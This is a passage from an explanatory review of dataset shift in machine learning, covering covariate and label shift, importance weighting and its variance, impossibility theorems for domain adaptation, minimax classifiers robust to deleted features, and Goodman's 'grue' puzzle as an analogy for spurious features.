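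0.40 × 0.1 / (0.40 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9) = 0.69.

The probability that a message without the word "prize" is spam falls from 38% to 6%. A filter that blocks messages when they are at least 95% likely to be spam should no longer block a message just because it contains "prize". If the company knows the new spam rate, it can put it into the formula and keep everything else the same.

Storkey's method can estimate an unknown spam rate from unlabelled messages. It starts with a prior distribution over possible rates and updates it using the test inputs. Suppose "prize" appears in 40% of spam and 2% of other messages, and 58 of 1,000 inbox messages contain it. At a spam rate of 10%, the expected number is exactly 58, since 0.40 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.058. The observed count is about 16 times as probable under a rate of 10% as under 15%, and about 67 times as probable as under 5%. The method then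 averages its predictions over the possible rates, weighting each rate by its updated probability.

The estimate depends on P(x|y) staying the same. Suppose the spam rate is still 50%, but spammers have learned to avoid the word, which now appears in only 20% of spam. It then appears in 11% of all messages. An analyst who assumes the word still appears in 40% of spam would conclude that the spam rate has fallen to about 24%.

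### Why the direction of causation matters

A company could instead fit a model of P(y|x) directly, without considering what causes what. The model would give a message with "prize" a 95% chance of being spam and a message without it a 38% chance. Both figures are correct for the training distribution, so a test on held-out training mail would show no problem. Storkey warns that passing such a test does not show that a model will work after a shift. If y causes x, as with the faulty machines and the alarm, a change in P(y) makes the model's predictions wrong.

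Suppose the company has labelled training mail and sees that the share of messages containing "prize" has fallen from 21% in training to 5.8% in the inbox. If the sender's purpose determines the content, so that y causes x, the spam rate has fallen to 10%, and a message with the word has a 69% chance of being spam. If users read the content and then decide what to call spam, so that x causes y, the chance of spam is still 95% for messages with the word and 38% for those without it, and the overall spam rate is 41%. Both explanations fit the labelled training mail and the unlabelled inbox equally well.

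In the 2009 book, Storkey uses spam to illustrate prior probability shift, while Bickel and his co-authors treat their spam test on nine inboxes as covariate shift.

A few labels from the inbox would help the company choose between the two explanations. Among 20 labelled messages, it should expect about two to be spam under the first and about eight under the second. Storkey writes that a practitioner would be "negligent" not to check a model in the setting where it will be used. He makes an exception for single future events, such as an election, where the outcome comes too late to help. He also recommends comparing against a model that assumes no shift, because a method that allows for shift has more freedom to overfit and can do worse when nothing has changed.

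### The confusion of names

At the 2006 conference, Huang and colleagues called any difference between training and test distributions "sample selection bias". *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift* (Sugiyama and Storkey, 2006) used "covariate shift" for the same thing. Three years later, Storkey used "covariate shift" only when P(y|x) stays the same. All five members of Huang's group contributed to the book's chapter "Covariate Shift by Kernel Mean Matching".

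The book's chapters use "sample selection bias" inconsistently. Storkey reserves the term for selection that still depends on y once x is known, but Hein calls covariate shift "a special kind of sample selection bias".

Hein shows that selection cannot produce every covariate shift. A case's chance of entering a sample cannot exceed 100%, which limits how much more common an input can be in training than in the population. In the example of a line fitted to y = x², the input x = 0 was five times as common in training as at test time. Selection could cause this only by leaving out at least 80% of the population. If the training and test inputs follow normal distributions with the same variance but different means, the ratio of training density to test density has no upper limit, so no selection rule could produce the shift. Selection also requires every training input to be possible at test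 time, which is the reverse of the overlap condition for importance weights.

Confusing these terms can lead to the wrong correction. The 2007 account of the workshop mentions an economist who won a Nobel prize for work on "covariate shift", and a reader then identified him as Heckman. But in Heckman's problem, selection changes P(y|x). Someone who took the label literally and used importance weights could make the estimates worse, as in the example of working mothers.

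### The attempt to unify the terms

Moreno-Torres and colleagues found half a dozen other names for dataset shift, including "concept drift", "changing environments" and "fractures between data". They also found a published definition of covariate shift in which P(y|x) changes, although Shimodaira's term requires it to stay the same. To make the terms consistent, they divided problems by whether x causes y or y causes x. They kept the usual definitions of dataset shift, covariate shift and prior probability shift, but restricted covariate shift to problems where x causes y and prior probability shift to problems where y causes x. They defined concept shift as a change in P(y|x) but not P(x) when x causes y, or a change in P(x|y) but not P(y) when y causes x.

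Storkey's list had no separate entry for concept shift, although domain shift and source component shift can both change P(y|x). *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, uses an extreme example to show why concept shift is difficult. If all the "cat" and "dog" labels were swapped while the pictures stayed the same, nobody could detect the change from the pictures alone.

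Moreno-Torres and colleagues also mention cases where both factors change. They consider these rarer than other kinds of shift and currently "impossible to solve", but give no figures on how often they occur. The writer who attended the 2006 workshop had the opposite impression, that P(x) and P(y|x) usually both change in practice.

They treat sample selection bias as a cause of shift instead of a kind of shift. They adopt terms from research on missing data, in which "missing at random" means that selection depends only on x, and "missing not at random" means that it can also depend on y. Selection of the second type can produce any of the kinds of shift they define. Their other main cause is a changing environment, including opponents such as spammers who adapt to a filter. Separating causes from kinds removes much of the overlap in Storkey's list but leaves no distinct place for domain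 shift or source component shift.

The definitions require the analyst to know the direction of causation, which is not always clear. Moreno-Torres and colleagues say that in credit card fraud x causes y, because the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. But one could also say that a thief's intention to commit fraud causes the unusual purchases.

The paper also contradicts its definitions in the closing summary, which says that P(y|x), instead of P(x|y), stays the same in prior probability shift. If P(y|x) is the same and P(y) has changed, P(x) must have changed too, so the summary describes a case of covariate shift.

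Another mistake is in an example meant to show covariate shift moving the best boundary between two classes. The classes follow normal distributions centred on −1.5 and 1.5 in training, and on −1.5 and 0.5 at test time. If the classes are equally common, the best boundary moves from 0 to −0.5, so the more probable label changes for inputs between these values. P(y|x) has therefore changed, so this is not covariate shift.

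### Current terms and neighbouring fields

"Covariate shift" is still a standard term, and several of the 2026 papers on importance weighting use it in their titles. Many machine-learning authors now call the general problem "distribution shift" instead of "dataset shift", as the online textbook does. "Label shift" is now a common name for prior probability shift. Authors call a change in P(y|x) "concept shift" or "concept drift", and some still use "sample selection bias" for selection on x alone. Readers therefore have to check which distribution an author assumes is constant.

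Research on concept drift is older than the 2006 workshop, and the journal *Machine Learning* published a special issue on it in 1998. It typically deals with data that arrive over time, such as records of how someone uses a computer, so the analyst may be able to update the model as new labels arrive. Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed the name "concept shift" to match the other terms, but "concept drift" remained in use. Lenders have their own term, "reject inference", for the problem of never learning whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid.

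The term "domain adaptation" also remained in use. In his chapter of the 2009 book, Ben-David proposes the term for cases where the learner has labelled data from other tasks but only unlabelled data from the target task. That description fits the spam filter and its nine inboxes. NeurIPS's *Domain Adaptation Workshop* covered the same mismatch between training and test distributions without using the term "dataset shift".

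Storkey was unsure whether dataset shift should be a separate field. He described it as a special case of transfer learning, which uses information from several related settings to improve predictions in one of them. With several training datasets, an analyst can see how the settings differ before predicting for a new one. Since data were becoming abundant, he questioned whether the problem was best formulated with one labelled training set and one unlabelled test set.

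## A case in which only the inputs change and learning still fails

Ben-David's closing comment in the 2009 book gives an example in which covariate shift holds exactly and the training data are still useless. One fixed function labels every input, so P(y|x) is the same in both samples. But the training distribution produces only inputs that the function labels 1, and the test distribution produces only inputs that it labels 0.

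Ben-David concludes that the covariate shift assumption is "practically vacuous" unless the analyst also restricts which functions could have produced the labels. He reasons that the possible inputs usually far outnumber the cases in any sample. A spam filter that records the presence or absence of 40 words has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible inputs. If all were equally likely, 10,000 training messages and 10,000 inbox messages would have about one chance in 11,000 of sharing any input. Real messages cluster, so matches are more common, but they become rarer as the list of words grows. Where the two samples share no input, a constant P(y|x) is compatible with any combination of training and test labels.

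If the function is restricted to a certain form, labels at one set of inputs can help predict labels at another. Suppose a message is spam exactly when it has more than a certain number of links. If training messages with four links are legitimate and those with five are spam, the filter can classify a message with 30 links, even if no training message had more than ten. But the training data must still be enough to determine the function's values at the test inputs. If the training messages have up to ten links and all are legitimate, the cut-off could be anywhere from ten upwards, so the message with 30 links could be spam or legitimate.

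Ben-David makes a related objection to "universal" kernels, such as the Gaussian kernel in kernel mean matching. The method matches average features, which the analyst can only approximate from a finite sample. Even when the error in these averages is small, the error in the information that matters for prediction may be large.

### Two impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, turned the criticism into theorems. Their learner receives labelled training cases and unlabelled test inputs, and its error is compared with that of the best rule in a family H, such as all the cut-offs on one feature. They study covariate shift together with two other assumptions:

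- **Similar inputs.** For any two rules in H, the share of cases on which the rules disagree is nearly the same in training and test. The distance d is twice the largest difference between these shares.
- **A good common rule.** Some rule in H has a low error in both training and test. The quantity λ is the lowest possible sum of the two errors.

In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues had proved that the training and test errors of any rule in H differ by at most λ + d. Even a learner that ignores the test inputs can therefore succeed if the training and test inputs are similar (small d) and some rule in H does well on both distributions (small λ). The 2010 theorems show that assuming covariate shift does not make up for the lack of either condition.

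**Covariate shift and similar inputs do not guarantee that learning succeeds.** Suppose the inputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 999. The training cases are odd numbers, all with label 0, and the test cases are even numbers. Any interval contains almost the same share of the odd numbers as of the even numbers, so d is only 0.004 if H consists of cut-offs. The even numbers could all have label 0 or all have label 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases, because no number occurs in both training and test. The learner also receives the same data in both cases. Whatever rule it chooses, its test error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

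The general theorem covers any family of rules whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules in the family can label in every possible way. For any learner and any sample sizes, there is a labelling function for which the learner's error is at least 50% with a probability of at least 50%.

**Learning can fail under covariate shift even when one rule does well on both the training and test data.** Suppose the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and each rule predicts 1 below its cut-off and 0 above it. The training inputs are spread evenly over this range. Their labels are 1 below 0.7, 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and 1 above 0.9. All test inputs lie above 0.9.

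Without reweighting, the learner sets a cut-off of 0.7, which misclassifies only 10% of training cases, and so predicts 0 for every test case. Reweighting gives zero weight to training cases below 0.9, so the learner sets a cut-off of 1 and predicts 1 for every test case. This reduces the test error from 100% to zero if the test labels are 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are 0.

If the test labels are 0, P(y|x) above 0.9 differs between training and test, which violates the covariate shift assumption. Ben-David and his co-authors restore the assumption for the proof by dividing the region above 0.9 into alternating points, with training inputs only on odd points and test inputs only on even points. Covariate shift then holds whether the test labels are all 1 or all 0, and the learner again cannot tell which they are. A good common rule exists in either case. The cut-off at 1 has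 a total error of 20% if the test labels are 1, the cut-off at 0.7 has a total error of 10% if they are 0, and narrowing the regions makes both totals arbitrarily small. The theorem applies if H contains at least three rules that label successively more of some region as 1, which is true of cut-offs and linear classifiers.

Both theorems describe the worst case. They show that every learner fails for some labelling function, but that function may be one no analyst would expect, such as one whose labels alternate between neighbouring points.

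The constructions also violate overlap, since the test inputs never occur in training. Ben-David and colleagues reply that giving these inputs a tiny probability in training would not change the results, which is true for a sample of a given size. If the test inputs have a total training probability of one in a million, a sample of 10,000 cases has a 99% chance of containing none of them. But a large enough sample would reveal their labels, so when overlap holds, the argument shows only that no single sample size is enough for every such problem.

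### How much unlabelled data is enough?

Two years later, Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, showed that the required sample can be enormous even under very favourable conditions. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) states their theorem for a finite set of N possible inputs. Every input is at least half as common in training as at test time, so no importance weight exceeds 2. The family H contains only two rules, "always 1" and "always 0", and one of them is perfect on the test distribution. A single labelled test case would therefore show which rule to use. Without one, no learner can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ in every such problem if the training and test samples together contain fewer than

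√[(1 − 2(ε + δ)) N]

cases. For the filter with 40 words and ε = δ = 0.1, this is about 812,000.

The square root comes from the birthday problem, in which a surprisingly small group is likely to include two people with the same birthday. Suppose a random half of the inputs have label 1 and the rest have label 0. Training cases come from all the inputs, but test cases come from only one of the halves, and the learner has to find out which. Since the labels follow no pattern, an unlabelled test input is informative only if it also appears in the training sample. Such a match becomes likely once the combined sample size is around √N.

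The problem remains even when nearby inputs must have the same label. In another version of the theorem, the inputs have d features between 0 and 1, and inputs with different labels must be at least 1/L apart. The number N in the formula then becomes (L + 1)ᵈ. With 20 features and L = 3, this is 4²⁰, the same 1.1 trillion as before.

Ben-David and Urner also show that most of the large sample can be unlabelled test inputs. Their method divides the input space into small boxes, discards every training case in a box that contains no test input, and fits the best rule in H to the remaining cases. If the classes are separated by a margin, H contains a suitable rule, and the weights are bounded, then the number of labelled cases the method needs depends on the VC dimension in the usual way.

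Unlabelled data are especially useful when the labels are known but no rule in H fits them all. The survey gives an example with three points on a line, −1, 0 and 1, labelled 1, 0 and 1. A single cut-off, in either direction, can correctly label 0 and one of its neighbours, but not all three points. If the test distribution contains only 0 and one neighbour, a learner that sees no test inputs cannot know which neighbour it is, however many training labels it has, but one unlabelled test case at −1 or 1 is enough to identify it.

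### The second moment of the weights

The two-rule problem becomes easy if the analyst already knows the weights. Any training case with a weight of 2 comes from the half that produces the test cases, so its label gives the answer. In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010), Cortes, Mansour and Mohri studied how quickly the weighted training loss approaches the true test loss when the weights are known.

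Consider one fixed rule whose loss always lies between 0 and 1. The weighted loss on a random training case has the right expected value, by the importance-weighting identity. Its variance is at most E_train[w²], the second moment, or mean square, of the weights. Bernstein's inequality limits how far an average of bounded random terms is likely to stray from its expected value. It gives, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

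R ≤ R̂_w + 2M log(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 E_train[w²] log(1/δ)/n),

where R is the rule's expected test loss, R̂_w its weighted average loss on n training cases, and M the largest weight.

In the example of a line fitted to y = x², the weights of 0.2, 1 and 5 have a second moment of 2.92. For 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the bound allows an error of 0.043, compared with 0.025 without shift. The largest weight has little effect on the bound here, because its term shrinks as 1/n while the second-moment term shrinks only as 1/√n. The effective sample size is approximately n divided by the second moment.

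Cortes and colleagues extend the bound to whole families of rules, and to weights with no upper limit, as long as the weights' second moment is finite. The error then shrinks roughly as n^(−3/8) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes about 6.3 times as much data instead of four times. They also prove a lower bound: if H contains a rule that is always wrong and the weights vary enough, the weighted loss of some rule is off by at least √((E_train[w²] − 1)/(4n)) with a probability that does not vanish as n grows. The guaranteed probability is only about 0.1%, so this is weak evidence about how often large errors occur.

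If the inputs are normally distributed and the test inputs have standard deviation σ, the second moment of the weights is finite only when the training inputs have a standard deviation above σ/√2, or about 0.71σ. In an experiment with two features, weighting worked well when the training standard deviation was 0.75σ. At 0.3σ, the error stayed close to 50% even with 5,000 training cases. A few extreme training cases represent the whole outer part of the test distribution, and the fitted rule depends on their labels.

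Analysts often respond by capping the largest weights. In the experiment with a ratio of 0.75, capping made no difference until it affected the top 1% of weights, and then it made the results worse because the large weights were correct. Sorting the weights into groups and using each group's average worked better than using the exact weights.

### Overlap with many features

The second moment of the weights can grow exponentially with the number of features. Suppose each feature is normal with variance 1, and its mean is 0 in training and 0.3 at test time. The weight for a single feature is exp(0.3x − 0.045), and the mean of its square over the training distribution is e^0.09, or about 1.09. If the features are independent, the weight for a whole input is the product of the weights for its features, so the second moments multiply. With 100 features, the second moment is e^9, or about 8,100.

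| Number of features | Mean squared weight | Effective size of 100,000 training cases | Accuracy of the best classifier for the source of a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 91,000 | 56% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 41,000 | 68% |
| 50 | 90 | 1,100 | 86% |
| 100 | 8,100 | 12 | 93% |

Each feature's training and test curves share 88% of their area, so someone who plotted the features one at a time might think the shift was small. The last column shows how well a classifier that uses all the features together can tell training cases from test cases when both are equally common. With 100 features, the weighted estimate of a rule's error rate can have a standard deviation of 28 percentage points, even though there are 100,000 cases.

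The analyst may not be able to tell from the weights how serious this is. The effective sample size computed from the weights in one such sample will usually be in the low hundreds instead of 12, because the inputs with the largest weights are so rare that the sample is unlikely to contain any.

Researchers in causal inference have the same difficulty when they compare people who received a treatment with people who did not. They need the two groups to be comparable given the recorded covariates, and they need overlap, meaning that everyone had some chance of being in either group. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes a tension between these requirements. Adding covariates usually makes comparability more plausible, but it also makes treatment more predictable, which weakens overlap. Zadrozny's advice to include in x every variable that affects selection has the same drawback,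 since each added variable can make the weights more extreme.

Many statistical methods require strict overlap, meaning that everyone's chance of treatment lies between fixed limits, such as 10% and 90%. In *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) proved that this assumption limits the average difference between the covariate means of the treated and untreated groups, and that the limit becomes tighter as the number of covariates grows.

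A bound on the importance weights similarly limits how far the feature means can shift. If the training features are independent and normal with variance 1, and no weight exceeds 10, the squared differences between the training and test means sum to at most 2 log 10, or about 4.6. Spread equally over 100 features, this allows a difference of 0.21 in each, less than the 0.3 in the example. Over 10,000 features, it allows only 0.02.

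The drop in effective sample size depends on each feature adding new information about where a case came from. If the 100 features were all copies of one, the effective sample size would stay at 91,000. Weights based on a summary of x, as in the 2026 work on latent-space weighting, can also help. If y depends on only ten of the 100 features and the analyst knows which ones, weights based on those ten give an effective sample size of 41,000.

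### Smoothness and learned representations

Analysts who cannot count on seeing the same input twice can assume that similar inputs have similar labels. The survey of domain adaptation theory describes a guarantee for the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each test case the label of the most similar training case. If the labels are smooth and the weights bounded, the rule's error approaches zero as the training sample grows, even though the rule uses no test inputs or weighting during training. The guarantee requires a number of training cases proportional to (1/ε)ᵈ⁺¹, where ε is the permitted error and d the number of features. Halving ε multiplies the number of cases required by eight with two features, and by about two million with 20. A narrower family of rules, such as linear classifiers, can need far less data, but only if the true relation is close to linear at the test inputs as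 well.

Another approach, which Ben-David discusses in chapter 5 of the 2009 book, is to look for a new representation of x in which training and test cases look alike. This might work because the bound on the difference between training and test error also applies to the new features, so test error is at most the training error plus λ + d. The analyst can estimate the training error from the labelled cases and d from the unlabelled ones, then search for features that make both small. Estimating λ, however, requires labels from the test distribution.

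In the example with odd numbers for training and even numbers for testing, a feature can map 0 and 1 to 0, 2 and 3 to 1, and so on. This feature has the same distribution in training and test. If the odd numbers have label 0 and the even numbers have label 1, the rule "always 0" has no training error but is wrong about every test case. The original numbers satisfy covariate shift, but the feature turns it into conditional shift, because each feature value has label 0 in training and label 1 at test time. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2019) gives another such counterexample to the widespread belief that matching feature distributions and a low training error are sufficient.

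Making the features match can also throw away information that predicts y. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that this loss may be greater for test cases than for training cases, and then it will not show up in the training error. The paper proposes a bound that directly measures the lack of overlap between the learned features.

More recent theory replaces the worst case with an average. In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) describe the analyst's prior knowledge as a probability distribution over possible problems, each consisting of a training input distribution, a test input distribution and a labelling function shared by both. After seeing the data, the best learner predicts the most probable label at each test input. They measure the remaining uncertainty by the entropy of the test labels given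 the data, and prove that this entropy sets a lower limit on the error of any learner. They argue that worst-case bounds give too much importance to problems that are hard but rare.

This approach makes Ben-David's demand for a restriction more precise. If every labelling of the even numbers is equally likely, each test label has an entropy of one bit, and every learner is wrong half the time on average. If instead each even number has a 90% chance of sharing the label of the odd numbers around it, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, and copying that label gives an average error of 10%, the lowest any learner can achieve. Unlimited training data would not change either result, because it would include no labels for even numbers. The analyst therefore cannot check the 90% figure against the training data and has to get it from knowledge of the subject or from labelled test cases.

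## A deleted feature: what the framing says about the features a model uses

In Ben-David's examples, the learner fails because the training data contain no labels for the inputs that occur at test time. A similar failure can happen with features. If two features always occur together in training but not later, a model can rely on either one and look equally good until it is used. This matters for the claim that researchers on covariate shift dealt with changed inputs but said little about which features a model relies on.

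### Shape and background

Suppose an analyst wants to label photographs of objects. Each photograph has a shape S and a background B, and each of these is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The rule "use S" predicts that the label equals S, and the rule "use B" predicts that it equals B. At test time, the background is unrelated to the shape or the label.

Suppose the label always equals the shape, and in training the background always equals it too. Covariate shift holds, because the label depends on the shape in the same way in training and test. The rules "use S" (shape) and "use B" (background) both classify every training photograph correctly, so their training losses are zero however the photographs are weighted. At test time, "use S" is never wrong and "use B" is wrong half the time. Half of the unlabelled test photographs combine a shape and a background that never occurred together in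 training, so overlap fails, and having the same P(y|x) in training and test does not make up for it. We can tell from these photographs that the training data lack some combinations, but not which of the two features the label follows.

Now suppose the background equals the shape in only 95% of training photographs. Each matching combination makes up 47.5% of the training data and 25% of the test data, so its weight is 0.53. Each conflicting combination makes up 2.5% of the training data and has a weight of 10. Weighting raises the measured error of "use B" from 5% to 50%, its true test error. It also reduces the effective sample size to about 190 for 1,000 photographs.

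In this case an analyst would choose "use S" even without weights, because it makes no training errors. The weights affect the choice if shapes are hard to recognise. Suppose the best available shape detector misreads 8% of shapes, whatever the background. Its unweighted error is worse than the 5% of "use B", but weighting raises the estimated error of "use B" to 50% and leaves the detector's at 8%. With 1,000 photographs, the 50% estimate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the analyst is very unlikely to choose the wrong rule.

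The result is different if the shape is an imperfect guide to the label. Suppose the shape matches the label 90% of the time, in training and at test. The background matches the label 95% of the time in training, and the two kinds of mismatch are independent. For a training photograph with S = 1 and B = 0, the probability of label 1 is

0.90 × 0.05 / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.32.

At test time the background carries no information, so the probability is 0.90. P(y|x) has changed, so the covariate shift assumption fails. An analyst who uses importance weights anyway will still prefer the wrong rule, because the weights correct how often shape and background conflict, but not the labels of the photographs in which they do.

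| Training data | Rule | Training error | Weighted training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label equals shape, background always matches | Use S | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Use B | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Label equals shape, background matches in 95% | Use S | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | Use B | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Shape matches label in 90%, background in 95% | Use S | 10% | 34% | 10% |
| | Use B | 5% | 16% | 50% |

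When the shape predicts the label imperfectly, the analyst could avoid the problem by leaving the background out of x. The label matches the shape with probability 0.90 in both training and test, so a model that uses only the shape faces no shift. Zadrozny advised adding variables to x until covariate shift holds, but here adding the background makes it fail. The analyst can use the definition of covariate shift to identify the background as a problem only if they already know how the labels relate to the features at test time.

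### A classifier that expects to lose its best features

In chapter 10 of the 2009 book edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Amir Globerson and three co-authors consider features that disappear after training. For instance, spammers may stop using a word, or some of a camera's pixels may die. A classifier that gives a large weight to one such feature will do badly without it. Since nobody knows in advance which features will disappear, they plan for the worst case. An imagined opponent deletes the K most useful features from each training example by setting them to zero, and they train the classifier to do as well as possible with the rest.

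The classifier is a linear support vector machine. It gives each feature a coefficient, collected in w, and predicts from the sign of the score w·x. The labels y are +1 and −1. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w·x), is zero if the score is on the correct side by at least 1. The full problem is

min over w of ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ max over αᵢ of [1 − yᵢ w·(xᵢ∘(1 − αᵢ))]₊.

The list αᵢ has a 1 for each of the K features that the opponent deletes from example i and a 0 for every other feature. The symbol ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and [ ]₊ replaces negative values with zero. The constant C weights the losses relative to the size of the coefficients. The problem is called minimax because the analyst minimises a loss that the opponent maximises.

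Suppose a spam message contains the words "prize", "winner" and "claim", with coefficients of 2.0, 0.2 and 0.1. Its score is 2.3, so the ordinary hinge loss is zero. If K = 1, the opponent deletes "prize", the score falls to 0.3 and the loss rises to 0.7. With coefficients of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, the score again starts at 2.3 but falls only to 1.5, so the loss stays at zero. The minimax problem therefore favours classifiers that spread weight over several features.

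For any given w, the opponent does most damage by deleting the K features with the largest yᵢwⱼxᵢⱼ, their contributions to the correct answer. Globerson and colleagues used this fact to avoid trying every possible deletion, which would be infeasible, and rewrote the problem as a convex quadratic programme. They also considered an opponent who must delete the same K features from every example, which is closer to what happens when a word falls out of use. That problem appears much harder, and they could solve it only when there were few possible sets of features to delete.

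They tested the method on three kinds of data:

- The artificial data had 20 features, one of which had a coefficient of 5 in the true relation while the others had −2. The researchers deleted the strong feature from the test cases with increasing probability. The error of an ordinary support vector machine rose, while the minimax classifier's error, with K = 1, stayed roughly constant.
- The second test used handwritten digits, with 12 pairs that a linear classifier finds hard to tell apart, such as 4 and 9. Training used 50 images of each digit. As the researchers deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random from the test images, the minimax classifier lost less accuracy than the ordinary one.
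- For the spam test, they trained on 4,000 emails and tested on 7,500 from three other inboxes, with 206,908 words as features. They deleted nothing artificially.

| Spam test | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support vector machine | 77.20% | 90.02% |
| Minimax classifier, K = 14 | 86.63% | 94.03% |

The minimax classifier made about 41% fewer errors in the spam test. This is the strongest of the three results, because the difference between the inboxes was real and the researchers chose K on a separate set of emails. The digit test was easier for the method because they chose K using labelled images that had lost pixels in the same way as the test images. An analyst facing an unknown shift would not have such images. The chapter compares the method only with an ordinary support vector machine, so it does not show whether importance weights would have helped as much.

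Although the chapter's title mentions covariate shift, deleting features generally changes P(y|x). In Storkey's spam example, a message without the word "prize" has a 38% chance of being spam. If spammers stop using the word, the chance rises to about 50%, even though the message is the same. The minimax method does not need P(y|x) to stay the same. It mainly assumes that the change consists of deletions, but the authors acknowledge that spammers also add innocent words and alter spellings.

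The method limits reliance on any few features, but it doesn't distinguish good features from bad ones. Suppose shape and background are each coded as −1 or +1 and always match in training. With K = 1, the opponent deletes whichever contributes more, so the best solution gives both the same coefficient, as an ordinary support vector machine does. When shape and background conflict at test time, their contributions cancel and the score is exactly zero. The classifier therefore gives no prediction for half of the photographs, even though the shape gives the right answer for all of them.

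### Green, grue and the choice of variables

Trusting the shape more than the background needs a justification. In *Projection and Projectability*, chapter 2 of the same book, Corfield treats finding one as part of the philosophical problem of induction, the problem of deciding which regularities we can expect to continue at other times and places.

One of Corfield's examples is a digit classifier for which the top left pixel turns out not to matter. The pixel is dark in 80% of the training images and 20% of the test images. Corfield thinks most people would ignore the pixel and proceed if the distributions match without it, unless they suspected that something relevant had caused the change. Importance weights that included the pixel would be 0.25 for images where it is dark and 4 for images where it is light. They would reduce the effective sample size of 1,000 training images to about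 310 for no benefit.

People are confident in ignoring the pixel because they know that a corner of an image rarely helps identify a digit. Corfield points out that they would be much less sure if they had the same numbers with meaningless labels instead of pixels and digits. He also notes that matching the distributions is not enough, since mapping every input to a single point would do that too. A good projection must also group together inputs with similar values of P(y|x).

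Corfield relates this to a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. Goodman's term "grue" applies to things first observed before some future time t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The same observations seem to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but these imply different colours for emeralds first observed after t.

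The definition of "grue" mentions a time, but so does the definition of "green" if one starts from "grue" and "bleen", a matching word for things that are blue if first observed before t and green otherwise. Green then means "grue if first observed before t and bleen otherwise", and neither pair of words is simpler in its logical form. Goodman's answer was that "green" is entrenched in our language because people have used it successfully in past predictions. Corfield adds that people know something about minerals and light, and can't think of any connection between an emerald's colour and when someone first saw it. The same kind of knowledge can count against a generalisation that uses an ordinary word. Leaves that were green from May to July support "all leaves observed this year are green", but nobody expects this to hold in November.

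When the background always matches the shape, the rules "use S" and "use B" are like green and grue. They give the same answers on all the training data but different answers on new cases, so no calculation on the training data can distinguish between them.

Corfield looks to causes for a reason to choose. Even if all the coins in his pocket are silver, he could add a copper one, whereas he could not make an emerald blue. A regularity that rests on a cause is more likely to hold when circumstances change. He applies this to prediction using the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An analyst who believes that certain inputs cause the target has more reason to expect a classifier based on those inputs to keep working when the distribution of other variables changes. Corfield thus says directly which features a model should rely on, but he gives no algorithm, and he ends by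 hoping that researchers will find general methods for learning what stays constant.

### Why most researchers asked about weights

These two chapters are exceptions, and so is the book's interest in projections.

Most other researchers concentrated on weights partly because they wanted a low average error on the test distribution, a standard that does not distinguish between equally accurate rules that use different features. Shimodaira noticed the tension between this aim and practitioners' wish to interpret their models. Economists such as Heckman wanted the right coefficients instead, and Heckman warned about misleading predictors in selected samples. The neglect of features is therefore more typical of machine learning than of research on selection as a whole.

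Researchers could also assume that someone had already chosen sensible features. Corfield notes that someone predicting how fast people run considers their age, height and weight, and does not think of counting the whorls on their fingerprints. The brain–computer datasets of Sugiyama's group had between two and six features each. But this explains only some of the work, because nobody had hand-picked the 206,908 words in the spam test or the 12,600 genes in the tumour samples that Gretton's group used.

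The assumption that test inputs were available probably mattered more. An analyst who has the new photographs can see that the backgrounds have changed and calculate weights for that change. The analyst then has less need to ask which features would still be useful after a change that nobody has seen yet. Reweighting generally requires unlabelled data from the test distribution or knowledge of which variables to rebalance, which Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) describe as a major limitation in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*. Storkey was already cautious about how much test inputs can reveal. In his closing comment, he called it a "tough problem" to infer what has shifted from the inputs and the training labels alone.

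A defender of importance weighting could reply that a separate theory of features is unnecessary. If covariate shift and overlap hold and there is enough data, the weighted loss estimates the test loss, so a feature that causes test errors raises the estimate in proportion to the harm it does. The photographs with a 95% match support this reply, since weighting raised the measured error of "use B" to its true value. The argument applies only if the conflicting photographs appear in the training data and P(y|x) stays the same.

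It also assumes that a model which relies on the background makes mistakes on the conflicting photographs in training, but a flexible model may not. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) describes a classifier that has to tell cows from camels, where most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. The classifier can reach zero training error by calling green pictures cows and beige pictures camels, and memorising the exceptions. It will then misclassify new pictures of cows on sand. In the shape and background example, a model that follows B and memorises the 5% of conflicting photographs has no training loss for the weights to multiply. This is one reason why weighting needs separate study in deep neural networks.

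### Relations that stay the same across environments

Researchers began to ask directly which relations remain stable. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), Bernhard Schölkopf, a co-author of the chapter on kernel mean matching, and several colleagues argued that if x causes y, the process that produces y from x should not depend on how common each x is. A change in P(x) then gives no reason to expect one in P(y|x), and covariate shift is a natural assumption. If y causes x, the stable process is P(x|y), and P(y|x) will usually change when P(y) does. This argument gives a reason for Storkey's view that the analyst must consider the direction of causation. But the argument treats x as a whole, while in the photographs the shape could be a cause of the label and the background an effect of it.

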